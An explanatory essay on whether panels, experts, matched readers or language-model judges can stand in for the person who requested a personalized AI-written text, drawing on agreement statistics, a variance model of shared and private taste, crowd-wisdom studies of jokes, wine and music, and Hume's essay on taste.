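# Can independent readers judge a text written for someone else's taste?

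## Who can judge a text written for one person

In personalized text generation, an AI system writes something fitted to one person's tastes, circumstances and needs. Most of these systems are large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Developers need someone to judge the texts so that they can choose between systems and train better ones. The obvious judge is the requester, the person who asked for the text and for whom the system wrote it. Researchers have also used hired readers, experts and other language models instead, but how well any of them can stand in for the requester is an open question.

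A woman whose sister is about to marry might ask an AI system for a five-minute wedding speech in her own voice, about the summer the two of them sank a borrowed canoe. She might also tell it that an old friend is furious with her for backing out of a joint holiday, and want a reply that helps her think about the quarrel. People already use AI in similar ways. InsideHook's *The "Agony" or ChatGPT* describes Sarah Roth, a Minnesotan who took most of the speech for her sister's wedding verbatim from ChatGPT. Boston 25 News' *Is it OK to have AI text your boyfriend?* describes the artist Oliva Tai, who collects anonymous confessions from people who used AI, for example to write a breakup text or a birthday letter to a girlfriend's grandmother, or to win an argument.

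The main argument for letting the requester judge is that she knows how she talks, which stories her sister will recognize, and what the friend has forgiven before. Other readers know none of this unless she tells them, and she could hardly write it all down. *Personalized Generation In Large Model Era* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, says that only the target user can accurately determine whether a text fits that user's preferences and needs. *Language Models Don't Know What You Want* (2026) makes a similar case for tools that write long research reports, and its user study illustrates what asking requesters properly involves. Each of 21 computer scientists brought five papers and three questions of their own, spent about 45 minutes correcting the system's profile of them, and then rated the reports while explaining their reasons aloud.

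A developer may still want someone other than the requester to judge the text. Late at night, after an ugly exchange, the requester may rate a reply highly just because she enjoys seeing the friend called childish, and she might rate it lower by morning. Pride can also affect her rating. Roth, delighted with her speech, insisted that "it was all my ideas first", and a person who feels that way about a text is partly grading herself. Requester bias is anything like this that changes the requester's verdict without making the text better or better suited to her. It matters more once a developer trains a system on requesters' reactions, because the training then rewards whatever improves those reactions, including flattery.

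Cost is the more common reason to use a substitute judge. A developer comparing a dozen models on thousands of requests cannot send every draft back to the person who asked for it. *Personalized Turn-Level User Conversation Satisfaction Benchmark* (2026) builds an automated judge of how satisfied a particular user would be. It presents the judge as a cheaper, repeatable screening step before user studies and explicitly says it does not replace them.

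### The stand-ins and what they know

A stand-in is a person or model that judges a text in the requester's place. Stand-ins differ mainly in how much information they have about what the requester wants.

A lay panel is a group of ordinary readers who judge independently and whose verdicts the developer then combines. They see the speech, and perhaps the request, so they know little beyond the details given there, such as the canoe. An expert panel consists of readers trained in the relevant craft or field, such as speechwriters for the speech and counselors for the reply about the quarrel. They know much more than lay readers about speeches and quarrels but no more about this woman, and they may apply standards she does not hold. David Murray, who runs the Professional Speechwriters Association, told InsideHook that using ChatGPT for a wedding speech is cheating, because the worth of such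 a speech comes from the agony of writing it. He is judging how the text was made, so his objection would apply equally to two drafts from the same chatbot.

A matched panel uses information about the requester to choose the readers. Suppose 200 people, including the requester, have rated the same fifty short texts. The developer picks the ten other people whose ratings were closest to hers and shows them the new speech. They don't need to know anything about her, because they judge the speech by their own taste. The developer assumes that people who agreed with her before will agree with her again.

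An informed outsider, by contrast, learns about the requester and tries to judge on her behalf, setting personal taste aside. Her cousin would probably do this well, but researchers usually hire annotators and give them some notes about the user. In *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (Zhang, Liu and August, 2026), annotators read statements about a user, such as "user is a Java developer", and decided whether each should affect the answer to a given prompt. In *From Feelings to Metrics* (2026), annotators compared long answers to programming questions on seven dimensions, from the standpoint of a described user whom they did not resemble. Several admitted afterwards that they had skimmed the longest answers and relied on rules of thumb, so outsiders may not use the information they are given.

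The last kind is the persona-conditioned judge, a language model that is given a person's profile or record of past choices and asked to predict that person's verdict. The amount of information varies widely. *Judging with Confidence* (2025) gives the model only a sentence or two, telling it to judge as a technical specialist, or as a regular person with no expertise. Such personas aren't based on actual individuals. The judge in the satisfaction benchmark gets more information, in the form of a summary of one user's past ratings and conversations. *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026) goes further and builds its judge from demonstrations by a single evaluator, who makes a series of judgments, then watches a replay and explains them aloud.

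Even a detailed record may not contain what a judge needs. Xu and colleagues list several kinds of personal data that can be used for personalization, including profiles (age, occupation, location), documents the user has written, and behavior such as clicks and purchases. Old emails would help a judge decide whether the speech sounds like the requester, but they might contain nothing about the sister.

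Some experiments avoid this difficulty by inventing the requester. *PersonaCUABench* (2026), a test of AI agents that operate a computer for a user, has a language model play the user and rate the outcome against a full statement of what that user needs. Two human annotators rate the same outcomes using the dialogue, the final answer, the open browser tabs and sometimes a profile, but they do not see the original task. The simulated user therefore has better information than the annotators because it is given the full statement. With a real requester, such a statement exists only as far as she can give it. Zhang, Liu and August point out that most work on personalization nevertheless relies on invented personas, simulated users, synthetic dialogues or model judges.

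### Quality, liking and benefit

Suppose the system offers the requester three drafts of the speech. The first opens with a graceful line about love, builds steadily to the toast, and would suit almost any wedding. The second tells the canoe story the way she tells it, including the digressions, and adds a joke about the sister's former fiancé. The third keeps the story but leaves out the joke.

Most readers might well choose the first speech as the best written. The requester loves the second because it sounds like her and she is fond of the joke. She finds the third a little flat, but it is the one that lets her sister get through the evening without wincing, and the requester would mind very much the next day if her sister had winced. The first draft is best on general quality, which is how good the text is as a piece of writing of its kind, whoever asked for it. The second is best on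 liking, which is how much the requester enjoys or approves of the text. The third is best on benefit, which is how far the text serves her interests.

The reply about the quarrel separates liking from benefit more sharply, because both candidate replies can be equally well written. One assures her that she did nothing wrong, and the other mentions that she gave two days' notice and suggests a phone call. She will probably like the first better, but the second may do her more good if she wants to keep the friend. The unwelcome reply is not always the beneficial one, though. If the friend has bullied her for years, calling to apologize is bad advice, and the comforting reply is closer to the truth. A reader who sees only her message cannot easily tell which situation she is in.

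Some developers say they want their models to do more than please people. In *Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic describes the values it wants its Claude models to have and says it hopes people will leave conversations better off. It calls flattery corrosive, but it also calls paternalism and moralizing disrespectful, so someone judging whether a text benefits its reader can err in either direction.

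Xu and colleagues divide the matter differently, into three objectives: high quality, alignment with the user's instructions, and personalization. A stranger can check some instructions, such as the five minutes, but others, such as "in my own voice", need somebody who has heard her speak. Xu and colleagues define personalization as fitting the text to the user's personal data and preferences, which is close to liking. They place the user's needs under alignment with instructions, so benefit is not a separate objective.

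Choosing what a judge should assess is separate from choosing the judge. A developer can ask the same lay reader which speech is better, which one the requester would pick, or which one would serve the requester best, and an attentive reader could name a different speech each time. A panel asked only "Which is better?" will most likely judge general quality or go by its members' own taste, even if the developer wanted to know which speech the requester would like.

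### Measuring agreement

The simplest way to compare two judges is raw agreement, the share of cases in which they give the same verdict. For example, a requester might read 100 pairs of draft speeches and pick the better one in each, while a stand-in does the same without seeing her choices.

| | Stand-in picks first draft | Stand-in picks second draft | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requester picks first draft | 35 | 15 | 50 |
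| Requester picks second draft | 15 | 35 | 50 |
| Total | 50 | 50 | 100 |

They agree on 35 + 35 = 70 pairs, so raw agreement is 70%. A stand-in who tossed a coin would have matched her about half the time, however, and a coin knows nothing about weddings. Chance-corrected agreement takes this into account. Its best-known form is kappa (κ):

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

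The numerator is how much the judges agreed beyond chance, and the denominator is the most they could have agreed beyond chance. For the 100 pairs, κ is (0.70 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.20 / 0.50 = 0.4, so the stand-in's agreement is 40% of the way from chance to perfect. A κ of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and a negative value means worse.

The result depends on how chance is defined. In *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, Artstein and Poesio give an example in which two people sort 100 utterances into statements and requests for information, and again agree on 70. One person labels 30 utterances as statements and the other labels 40. If chance means that each person flips a fair coin, the corrected figure is 0.4, as before. Cohen's κ, the usual version, instead assumes that each person guesses each label as often as they actually used it. Chance agreement is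 then 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.54, and κ falls to about 0.35.

Lopsided verdicts make a much larger difference to chance agreement. If a requester and a stand-in each give a thumbs-up to 95% of replies, they would agree 90.5% of the time by chance alone (0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05). An observed agreement of 90% would then be slightly worse than chance, even though it sounds excellent.

Studies that collect choices between two texts often report accuracy, the share of pairs in which the stand-in picks the same text as the requester. This is raw agreement, with the requester's choice treated as correct. If guessing would match the requester half the time, κ is twice the accuracy minus one, so 60% accuracy corresponds to a κ of 0.2 and 80% to 0.6.

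Ratings on a scale need a different measure of agreement, because a 4 against a 5 is a smaller disagreement than a 1 against a 5. Krippendorff's alpha (α) can account for the size of each disagreement. It equals one minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance, and the researcher chooses how much each kind of disagreement counts. A common choice is to square the difference between ratings, so a 4 against a 5 counts as 1 and a 1 against a 5 counts as 16. Alpha also works with any number of judges and with missing ratings.

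Correlation measures whether two sets of ratings rise and fall together. If the requester rates three drafts 3, 4 and 5, and a stand-in rates them 1, 2 and 3, the correlation is perfect even though they disagree on the rating of every draft. The difference doesn't matter for choosing the best draft, but it does for predicting whether the requester will be satisfied, so the satisfaction benchmark adjusts its judge's scores to how each user uses the scale.

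With more than two judges, researchers usually average agreement over all pairs. Vanbelle, Engelhart and Blix (2025), in *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics*, describe a hypothetical case in which five obstetricians classify 20 fetal heart traces as normal or abnormal. Pairs agree on 73% of the traces on average, or 88% if one obstetrician who calls traces abnormal far more often than the others is excluded. In medicine it may be sensible to retrain that person, but on a panel of readers, the one who disagrees with the rest could be the only member who shares the requester's taste. Small studies can also give imprecise estimates. In this example, κ for the five obstetricians is 0.45, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.22 to 0.67.

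### What agreement among judges leaves open

All of these statistics can measure agreement between two panel members or between a panel member and the requester, and it is easy to mistake the first for the second. Suppose five readers judge the 100 pairs and make identical choices every time. Their κ with one another is 1. But if they all reward tidy structure and the requester does not care about it, they may match her choices in only 50 pairs, the same number as the coin, and adding five more readers like them would not improve the match.

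Statisticians call this the difference between reliability, the consistency of a measurement, and validity, its correctness. In *Agreement as a window to the process of corpus annotation*, Artstein (2012) gives the example of a mercury thermometer that repeats its readings to within 0.1 °C, which is more reliable than an infrared one that varies by 0.4 °C. The mercury thermometer would be just as reliable in the wrong room, but its readings would not be valid for the right one. Artstein and Poesio write that two observers of the same event may share a prejudice and both be wrong. Language models trained on much the same text could also share a prejudice.

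Artstein and Poesio write about tasks such as labeling utterances, where disagreement between judges means that either some of them are wrong or the labels do not suit the material. Taste allows a third possibility, because two readers who prefer different speeches can both be reporting their own preferences correctly. But if they were asked which speech the requester would pick, at least one of them is wrong about her taste.

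A stand-in's judgments of what the requester will like should be checked against her own choices, which she must make without seeing the stand-in's. *UXBench Pro* (2026), a benchmark for personalized conversation, calls for a similar check on automated judges before anyone uses them to compare assistants. If the requester judges the same pairs twice, her own choices won't match perfectly, because any rating mixes taste she shares with other readers, taste particular to her, and noise.

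Agreement with the requester's choices is a weaker check when a judge is assessing what benefits her, because those choices reflect her biases. A persona-conditioned judge that predicted all her choices would also predict her bias toward the reply that calls her friend childish. A judge meant to protect her interests must sometimes disagree with her, but an agreement score counts every disagreement as an error, even when the judge is right.

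## When the average of other readers predicts one reader

The cheapest way to predict what a requester will think of her wedding speech is to ask some strangers and average their ratings. A simple statistical model shows how well this can work. It treats each rating as the sum of three parts:

rating = shared taste + private taste + noise

Shared taste is the part of a rating that readers have in common. For example, nearly everyone marks down a speech that peters out before the toast. Private taste is the stable part specific to one reader, such as the requester's fondness for digressions. Noise is the part that would change if she rated the same speech again next week.

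The model describes how a reader's ratings vary from text to text. If the total variance of those ratings is 1, the variances of shared taste (S), private taste (P) and noise (N) add up to 1.

### Random readers and matched readers

If a panel of n randomly chosen readers rates the same texts as the requester, the correlation between her ratings and the panel's average ratings is the covariance of the two divided by the product of their standard deviations.

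- The covariance is S, because shared taste is all that her ratings and the panel's average have in common.
- The variance of her ratings is 1.
- The panel's average contains the whole shared part, since every member has it. The members' private tastes and noise are unrelated to one another, so averaging shrinks their variance from 1 − S to (1 − S)/n. The variance of the average is therefore S + (1 − S)/n.

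Putting these together gives:

correlation = S / √(S + (1 − S)/n)

If the shares are 0.4 for shared taste, 0.4 for private taste and 0.2 for noise, one random reader correlates 0.40 with the requester, and the average of ten correlates 0.59. As the panel grows, the correlation approaches but never exceeds √S, about 0.63, because averaging cancels out the panel members' quirks without adding information about the requester's. A judge who knew both the shared taste and the requester's private taste would reach √0.8, or 0.89, and only noise would prevent a perfect correlation.

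A matched panel can exceed the limit of 0.63. If its members share half of the requester's private taste, their overlap with her rises from 0.4 to 0.6, and 0.6 replaces S in the formula. One such reader correlates 0.60 with her, about as well as the average of 14 random readers. The average of three such readers correlates 0.70 with her, which is higher than the average of any number of random readers can reach.

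Many studies ask readers to choose between two texts, so it helps to convert these correlations into agreement on pairs. If ratings follow a bell curve, two judges whose ratings correlate at r will prefer the same text in a fraction 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π of pairs.

| Judge | Correlation with the requester | Agreement on pairs |
|---|---|---|
| One random reader | 0.40 | 63% |
| Ten random readers | 0.59 | 70% |
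| Unlimited random readers | 0.63 | 72% |
| One matched reader | 0.60 | 70% |
| Three matched readers | 0.70 | 75% |
| Judge who knows her shared and private taste | 0.89 | 85% |

On this measure, three well-matched readers beat ten strangers by only five pairs in a hundred. A test with 100 pairs could easily miss a difference of that size.

The figures for matched readers apply when they all share the same half of her private taste. They would predict her better if each resembled her in a different way, such as one who also loves digressions and another who also enjoys jokes at the family's expense. If the matched readers' private tastes resembled each other only because each resembled hers, three of them would reach 0.73, and the limit for a large panel would rise from 0.77 to 0.85.

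### How much taste people share

Psychologists have measured the shares for several kinds of things, though mostly for pictures and sounds. Leder, Goller and colleagues (2016), in *Private and Shared Taste in Art and Face Appreciation*, had 95 women rate 100 abstract artworks and 100 male faces, then rate them all again a week later. The second round is what allowed the researchers to separate private taste from noise. Among the women who rated by their own taste, the variance divided as follows:

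| | Shared taste | Private taste | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract art | 16% | 47% | 23% |
| Faces | 45% | 26% | 18% |

Most of the remainder comes from differences in how generously each woman scored overall, which don't affect a correlation. Without those differences, the formula gives a limit for a random panel of about 0.43 for abstract art and 0.71 for faces.

Other researchers have directly measured the correlation between one person's ratings and the average of everyone else's. *Continuous ratings of movie watching reveal idiosyncratic dynamics of aesthetic enjoyment* lists values of 0.85 for faces, 0.60 for natural landscapes and 0.31 for artworks. A panel's average may therefore predict individual ratings well for one kind of material and poorly for another. Placing stories and poems on this range requires studies of how much readers agree about creative writing.

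A panel's average can look like a much better guide to one person's taste than it is. In *Intense Beauty Requires Intense Pleasure*, two people's beauty ratings of the same images correlated 0.40 on average, the same as in the worked example. When the researchers split the raters into two random halves, the halves' average ratings correlated 0.976, so a second panel would have given almost exactly the same averages as the first. But under the model, the correlation between a panel's average and any one rater's ratings would still be limited to about 0.63.

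### Where the assumptions fail

The most serious assumption is that shared taste counts equally for everyone. If it accounts for only 0.1 of the variance in one requester's ratings, the average of a random panel can't correlate above 0.32 with her ratings, however large the panel is. If she tends to dislike what most people like, the correlation is negative, and adding readers makes the panel more reliably wrong about her. Such people seem to be rare for some material. In the study of beauty ratings, 80% of people had an average correlation with the others between 0.2 and 0.5, and only 5% fell below that range. A developer who reports a panel's average accuracy over all requesters would hardly notice that the panel fails this 5%.

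The formula also assumes that the panel members' private tastes are unrelated. Readers hired through one website or from one profession may share a taste that the requester lacks, and averaging their ratings doesn't remove it. If this shared taste made up 0.2 of the members' ratings, the limit would fall from 0.63 to 0.52.

The shares also depend on which texts people compare. Leder and colleagues chose images that differed widely in appeal because a more uniform set could exaggerate private taste. Drafts from several good language models may well be such a set. If none of them is clumsy or off topic, readers have less to agree about, and more of the remaining variation will be private taste and noise.

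Finally, these studies used things that nobody had made for a particular person. The requester's reaction to the canoe story depends partly on whether it happened that way and whether her sister will laugh. In the model this counts as private taste, but even a matched reader who loves the same novels won't know these things. Personalizing a text probably makes strangers worse at predicting the reaction of the person it was written for.

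### The size of the error

Predicting the requester's actual rating takes more than a high correlation. Müller-Trede, Choshen-Hillel and colleagues (2018) developed a theory for this problem in *The Wisdom of Crowds in Matters of Taste*. Earlier work on the wisdom of crowds had shown that the average of many people's guesses about a fact, such as a film's box-office takings, is usually more accurate than one person's guess. Müller-Trede and colleagues asked whether averaging could also help people predict their own enjoyment.

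Their formula, which Fujisaki, Honda and Ueda (2022) set out in *A simple cognitive method to improve the prediction of matters of taste*, splits the average squared difference between a judge's ratings and the requester's into three terms:

error = (M_judge − M_requester)² + (σ_judge − ρσ_requester)² + (1 − ρ²)σ_requester²

Here M is a person's average rating, σ is the standard deviation of that person's ratings, and ρ is the correlation between the judge's ratings and the requester's. The first term grows when one person is more generous than the other. The second grows when the judge's ratings are too extreme given their weak correlation with the requester's, so a judge who knows little about her taste should stay near the middle of the scale. The third is the error that would remain after the best possible rescaling of the judge's ratings.

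Suppose everyone's ratings, on a scale from 0 to 100, have the same average and a standard deviation of 20, and the shares are 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 as before. Using one random reader's ratings as predictions gives an error of 0 + 144 + 336 = 480. Predicting the requester's own average rating for every text does better, with an error of 400. Using the average of ten readers lowers the second term to about 3 and the third to 261, so the total is 264. Most of the improvement comes from the second term, because an average of ten ratings is seldom extreme. Fujisaki and colleagues say that crowds help in matters of taste mainly in this way.

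According to Müller-Trede and colleagues, how much a person gains from consulting a crowd depends on how three factors interact. Taste discrimination is the ratio of signal to noise in her judgments, or how clearly she can tell what she likes. Crowd diversity is how much the members differ from one another, and similarity is how close their preferences are to hers. IESE Insight's *Taste Test* explains that almost any outside opinion helps someone unfamiliar with a subject, while someone who knows it well does better with opinions from people of similar taste.

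They tested the theory in two laboratory studies. In one, 108 people rated musical pieces from many genres and said how familiar they were with each. In the other, people watched clips from short films, predicted how much they would enjoy the full films, and came back a week later to watch and rate them. In both studies, simple averages of other participants' judgments predicted a participant's taste. Crowds of about 10 to 15 people could be enough if they balanced similarity and diversity well. This fits the variance model, in which ten random readers come close to the limit.

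A developer can also change what they ask panel members to report. Fujisaki and colleagues asked 543 Japanese adults rating paintings and 56 students rating songs how much they liked each item and how much the average person would like it, then averaged the two answers. This blended answer predicted other participants' ratings better than a person's own liking did. One blended answer predicted about as well as the opinions of 1.9 people in the music study and 1.4 in the painting study. The method makes a reader's answer less extreme and moves it toward public taste, which helps when the target is a randomly chosen person but adds no information about a particular requester.

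*Silence Routing* (Fujisaki and Yang, 2026) reused the music ratings to simulate a panel whose members could also say nothing. Listeners gave opinions only on the pieces they had found easiest to judge. Among those who gave an opinion, the listeners whose own liking differed most from their guess about the public's reported that guess instead. Over a wide range of settings, this predicted individual ratings better than averaging everyone's own liking. When every listener had to give an opinion on every piece, no setting gave a stable improvement.

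They suggest that abstaining helps because people's ratings of pieces they find hard to judge are mostly noise. But the earlier analysis of the same students found that the harder a piece was to judge, the better a listener's rating predicted other people's, probably because hesitant listeners gave middling scores, which are never far from anyone else's. Letting panel members abstain may still be worthwhile, but this small dataset does not show why it works.

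### A hundred jokes

The variance model assumes that the matched panel resembles the requester. In practice, a developer has to estimate that resemblance from past ratings and may choose the wrong people. Analytis, Barkoczi and Herzog (2017), in *Social learning strategies for matters of taste*, studied how many past ratings this takes. They used ratings of jokes, which are short texts. Visitors to a website had rated 100 jokes from −10 to +10, and the researchers kept 14,000 people who had rated every one.

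The researchers divided these people into communities of 250 and set aside 25 jokes as a test. They used each person's ratings of 5 to 75 of the other jokes to work out who in the community had a similar sense of humor. Each strategy then predicted which joke the person found funnier in each of the 300 possible pairs of test jokes. They repeated the procedure 2,000 times.

| Strategy | Ratings used to predict a person's choice |
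|---|---|
| Random other | One community member picked at random |
| Whole crowd | Everyone in the community, with equal weight |
| Similar crowd | Everyone whose similarity to the person is above a threshold |
| Similarity-weighted crowd | Everyone, with more weight on more similar people |
| Clique | The ten most similar people, with equal weight |
| Doppelgänger | The single most similar person |
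| Similar options | The person's own ratings of similar jokes |

The whole crowd is a lay panel and the clique is a matched panel. A random other person predicted about 54% of choices, barely better than chance. Two people's ratings correlated only 0.11 on average, which by the conversion above implies agreement on 53.5% of pairs. The researchers also calculated that a person whose every rating equaled the crowd's average would correlate 0.33 with the others. This equals √0.11, so the simple model describes this large set of real ratings well. The model also implies that even the whole crowd's average would pick the joke a typical person finds funnier only about 61% of the time.

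With few past ratings, the whole crowd and the similar crowd, which leaves out people with dissimilar taste, did best. The clique and the similarity-weighted crowd overtook the whole crowd only after about 15 past ratings. To beat the similar crowd, the similarity-weighted crowd needed about 20 and the clique about 35. Strategies that mostly average were best for more than four-fifths of people when the fewest ratings were available, but for only a tenth when there were 75.

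Matching fails at first because a few ratings give a poor estimate of similarity. A correlation calculated from ten jokes has a standard error of about 0.33 when the true value is near zero. People's actual similarity varied much less, with a standard deviation of 0.13. Among 249 candidates, the ten who look most similar after ten jokes will therefore mostly be people who agreed with the target on those jokes by chance. The doppelgänger strategy suffers most because it relies on a single apparent match, and it was almost never the best strategy for anyone.

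Averaging over more people protects against such mistakes. When Analytis and colleagues varied the size of the clique, about 100 people worked best when there were few past ratings, and about 30 when there were the most. If the results for jokes also hold for speeches, the matched panel of ten described earlier, which a developer chose after fifty shared ratings, is probably somewhat too small.

The gain from matching varied a great deal between people. For those with the most mainstream sense of humor, the whole crowd predicted more than 70% of choices, and some of them never did better with a strategy that relied heavily on similarity. For people whose taste ran against the crowd's, the whole crowd did worse than a coin toss. The clique was the best strategy for them even with few past ratings, because a rough guess about who resembled them predicted their choices better than a majority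 with different taste. The gain also depended on whether the community contained people like them. Of two people equally far from the average, the one whose similarity to others varied more had closer matches.

The jokes dataset is unusually well suited to matching because everyone rated the same items. Usually no one else has read a requester's past wedding speech or reply to a friend, so these texts can't be used to compare her taste with other readers'. A developer who wants a matched panel would first have to ask requesters and panel members to rate a common set of texts, probably a few dozen, judging by the results for jokes. Ratings of general texts might still be a poor guide to how the requester will react to a text about her own family.

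### Whose opinion to ask for

People seem to know some of this when choosing their own advisers. *Receiving advice on matters of taste* (Yaniv, Choshen-Hillel and Milyavsky, 2011) reports four studies in which participants used recommendations to choose music. People who clearly distinguished what they liked from what they disliked sought a similar adviser's opinion over the majority's, while those with vaguer preferences did so less. This resembles the pattern in the jokes, where someone with many past ratings gained from similar people and a newcomer was better off with the crowd.

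Participants were strongly drawn to advisers whose past choices were similar to their own, and demographic similarity also influenced them. An adviser of the same age and background is easy to find but may not share the person's taste. The simulations with jokes are a reason to be cautious even about similar past choices, because an adviser may have agreed on three or four songs by luck.

Experts may predict one person's taste better than other amateurs do. *A recommender-network perspective on the informational value of critics and crowds* (Analytis, Kaushik and colleagues, 2024) compared 14 professional critics with 120 amateurs who had rated the same Bordeaux wines. An amateur's ratings correlated 0.27 on average with another amateur's and 0.36 with a critic's. Predictions from similar critics were right about 3 percentage points more often than predictions from similar amateurs. The researchers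 attribute this to the critics' consistency and to the number of wines they had rated, which made it easier to tell which critic an amateur resembled.

Adding more critics helped only a little, because they mostly agreed with one another. Their ratings correlated 0.60, while the amateurs' shared taste could account for only about 0.48 (0.36² / 0.27), so the critics also shared some taste that amateurs did not. The critics' advantage does not hold in every field. The researchers cite a study of films in which a large database of other viewers predicted ordinary viewers' tastes slightly better than critics did. An expert panel can therefore predict laypeople better than a lay panel can, but a developer would have to check this for the kind of text in question.

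### Forecasting and reporting

A well-known experiment seems to show that a stranger can predict a person's enjoyment better than the person can. Gilbert, Killingsworth and colleagues (2009), in *The surprising power of neighborly advice*, had undergraduate women forecast how much they would enjoy a five-minute speed date. According to Time, some women saw the man's photograph and a short profile that included his hometown and favorite film, among other details. Others saw only how much another woman had enjoyed a date with him, on a scale from 1 to 100. The women who saw the other woman's rating made more accurate forecasts. A second experiment, in which students forecast how they would feel about a peer's evaluation, gave the same result. The samples were small (25 and 88 people). Both the participants and independent judges wrongly expected the description to be more useful than the other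 person's report.

The stranger's advantage came from having already met the man, whereas the forecasters had to imagine the date. *Why the brain talks to itself* (Gilbert and Wilson, 2009) argues that people make systematic errors when they predict their feelings by imagining an event. *My Imagination vs. Your Feelings* (Walsh and Ayton, 2009) also found that other people's reports improved forecasts, although the reports had less influence when forecasters also had a description of the event.

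In the follow-up, *Predicting what we will like* (Eggleston, Wilson and colleagues, 2015), a stranger's reaction was sometimes as useful as a friend's for predicting what a person would like, and a friend's advice about what the person would like was sometimes no better than knowing how someone else had felt. When an informed outsider stands in for the requester, trying to imagine the requester's taste may therefore add less than expected to the outsider's own reaction. But these results were occasional, and the researchers argue that people rely too much on their knowledge of themselves and their friends, not that this knowledge is worthless.

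Unlike the women before their dates, a requester who has read the draft speech doesn't have to predict whether she will like it, because she already knows. A stranger who has read it has no more experience of it than she has, so the speed-dating result gives no reason to prefer the stranger's judgment.

A panel could still be useful if her report is noisy and the developer wants to know her lasting taste, which combines the shared and private parts, rather than tonight's rating. With shares of 0.4 for shared taste (S), 0.4 for private taste (P) and 0.2 for noise, her single rating correlates √(S + P), or 0.89, with her lasting taste. An unlimited random panel correlates √(S/(S + P)), or 0.71. But if private taste were only 0.1 and noise 0.5, the two figures would swap, and a large panel of strangers would measure her lasting taste better than her own single rating would. Other people's opinions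 therefore help most when a reader has poor taste discrimination, meaning she can barely tell what she likes.

In the available measurements, a person's own rating usually predicts their lasting taste better than the average of other people's ratings. Figures from Leder and colleagues imply that a woman's single rating predicts her lasting taste better than an unlimited panel's average, for both abstract art and faces. The same seems true of voices, even though people rate them less consistently. In *Appreciation of singing and speaking voices is highly idiosyncratic*, listeners' first and second ratings of the same recordings correlated only 0.49, which puts a single rating's correlation with lasting taste at about 0.70. An unlimited panel would reach only 0.50 to 0.64, because between 59% and 75% of the stable variation was private taste. The calculation covers only random noise. Flattery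 or pride could push a reader's verdict in the same direction each time she reads the text, which would make her look consistent.

After reading the text, the requester knows whether she likes the speech or the comforting reply about the quarrel. She still has to predict how the speech will sound to eighty people after dinner, or how she will feel if the friend stops answering. Someone who has given such a speech or lost a friend in such a quarrel may know more about this than she does.

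## Philosophical arguments about better judges and a person's own good

Philosophers have long debated whether some people have better taste than others, not just more experience. David Hume made the classic case that some do in *Of the Standard of Taste* (1757).

### True judges

Hume agrees that beauty is not a quality in things, but he argues that nobody treats all tastes as equal. He wants to limit the view that a thousand different feelings about one poem could all be right, which would make arguing about them pointless. The reasoning behind that view is that a feeling refers to nothing beyond itself, while a fact exists outside people's minds, so only one of a thousand opinions about it can be true. Hume replies that anyone who ranked John Ogilby, a minor 17th-century poet and translator, level with Milton would seem as absurd as a person who thought a molehill as high as a mountain.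 He thinks people accept that tastes are equal only when two works are close in merit.

His explanation is that some qualities in a work naturally tend to please, and that some people detect them better than others. He retells a story from *Don Quixote* in which two of Sancho Panza's kinsmen taste a cask of wine. Both call it good, except that one tastes a hint of leather and the other a hint of iron. Everyone laughs at them until somebody empties the cask and finds an old key on a leather thong, which shows that each had noticed something real.

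A true judge, for Hume, needs five traits, and he describes what goes wrong when each is missing.

| Trait | A judge who lacks it |
|---|---|
| Delicacy | Notices only the most obvious qualities |
| Practice | Is confused and hesitant |
| Comparison with other works | Admires trivial beauties |
| Freedom from prejudice | Lets friendship, enmity or the habits of the day distort the response |
| Good sense | Misses the design of the work and the reasoning in it |

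Hume holds that the standard of taste is the joint verdict of people who have all five traits. He admits such people are rare and hard to tell from pretenders, but he thinks whether someone has these traits is a question of fact, which people can debate like any other.

Even a good judge can misjudge a work at the wrong moment, so Hume wants the judge calm, attentive and already familiar with it. He says the excitement of a first reading confuses the response, and that a showy piece often pleases at first and then loses its appeal. In the rating model from the previous section, passing moods are noise that averaging removes. But showiness would raise nearly everyone's first rating, so the average of a hundred first readings would still be too high.

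For Hume, a critic free from prejudice can still judge a work for a particular audience. An orator has to work with the audience's opinions, interests and even prejudices, so a critic from another country or century must imagine being in that audience before judging the speech. An informed outsider tries to do something similar. For the wedding speech, this would mean hearing it as the sister and her guests would, whereas the reply about the quarrel has an audience of one.

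### Disagreement without fault

Hume thinks some disagreements come from differences in temperament and age rather than from a defect in either reader. A man may prefer Ovid, the poet of love, at twenty, Horace at forty and the historian Tacitus at fifty. Hume says people choose a favorite author as they choose a friend, for having a temperament like their own. When one reader prefers concise writing and another prefers rich writing, there is no standard for deciding between them.

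The customs of a time and place account for the rest. Readers in Hume's day had to make an effort to accept princesses who fetched water from the spring. Comedy was especially hard for people of another time or country to enjoy. French and English audiences disliked a play by the Roman author Terence in which the central female character never appears on stage, an absence Hume attributes to the reserve of the ancient Greeks.

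He makes an exception for morals. If a poem presents cruelty without showing disapproval, he counts that as a real flaw, whatever the customs of the poet's time. He would therefore treat the joke about the sister's former fiancé as a matter of temperament only if it is broad but not cruel.

These passages are in some tension with his advice about audiences. He tells the critic to take up the audience's position, yet he says that people try in vain to enter into feelings that belong to another age or temperament. The two claims are compatible if learning helps more with customs than with temperament. A well-read critic of fifty can explain why a man of twenty loves Ovid, but may not be able to tell which of two love poems the young man will prefer.

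Blameless differences among true judges also make it harder to define their joint verdict. Many readers of Hume's essay take the verdict to be whatever the judges agree on, but *The Chief Business of the True Judges in Hume's Standard of Taste* argues that it sets the standard because it includes their blameless differences. On this reading, a panel of excellent critics could properly return several rankings, and a developer or editor who averaged them would discard part of the verdict.

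### Why follow better judges?

Suppose the true judges agree that Horace's odes are finer than the songs a certain reader loves. The songs already give her pleasure and the odes give her none. In *Hume's Standard of Taste: The Real Problem* (2002), the philosopher Jerrold Levinson asked why someone in her position should care what ideal critics, as he calls true judges, enjoy. His answer has roughly four steps:

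1. Some works have pleased people across many ages and cultures, which is evidence that they can give unusually rewarding experiences.
2. People who fully appreciate these masterpieces have shown that they can detect such works, so their preferences among other works are evidence too.
3. These people know both the pleasures of great works and those of lesser ones, and they prefer the former.
4. An ordinary reader therefore has reason to think she would be better off if she learned to enjoy what they enjoy.

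This is an argument for educating one's taste. It gives the reader no reason to expect she will enjoy the odes tonight, and a requester who needs a speech by Saturday has no time to change their taste first.

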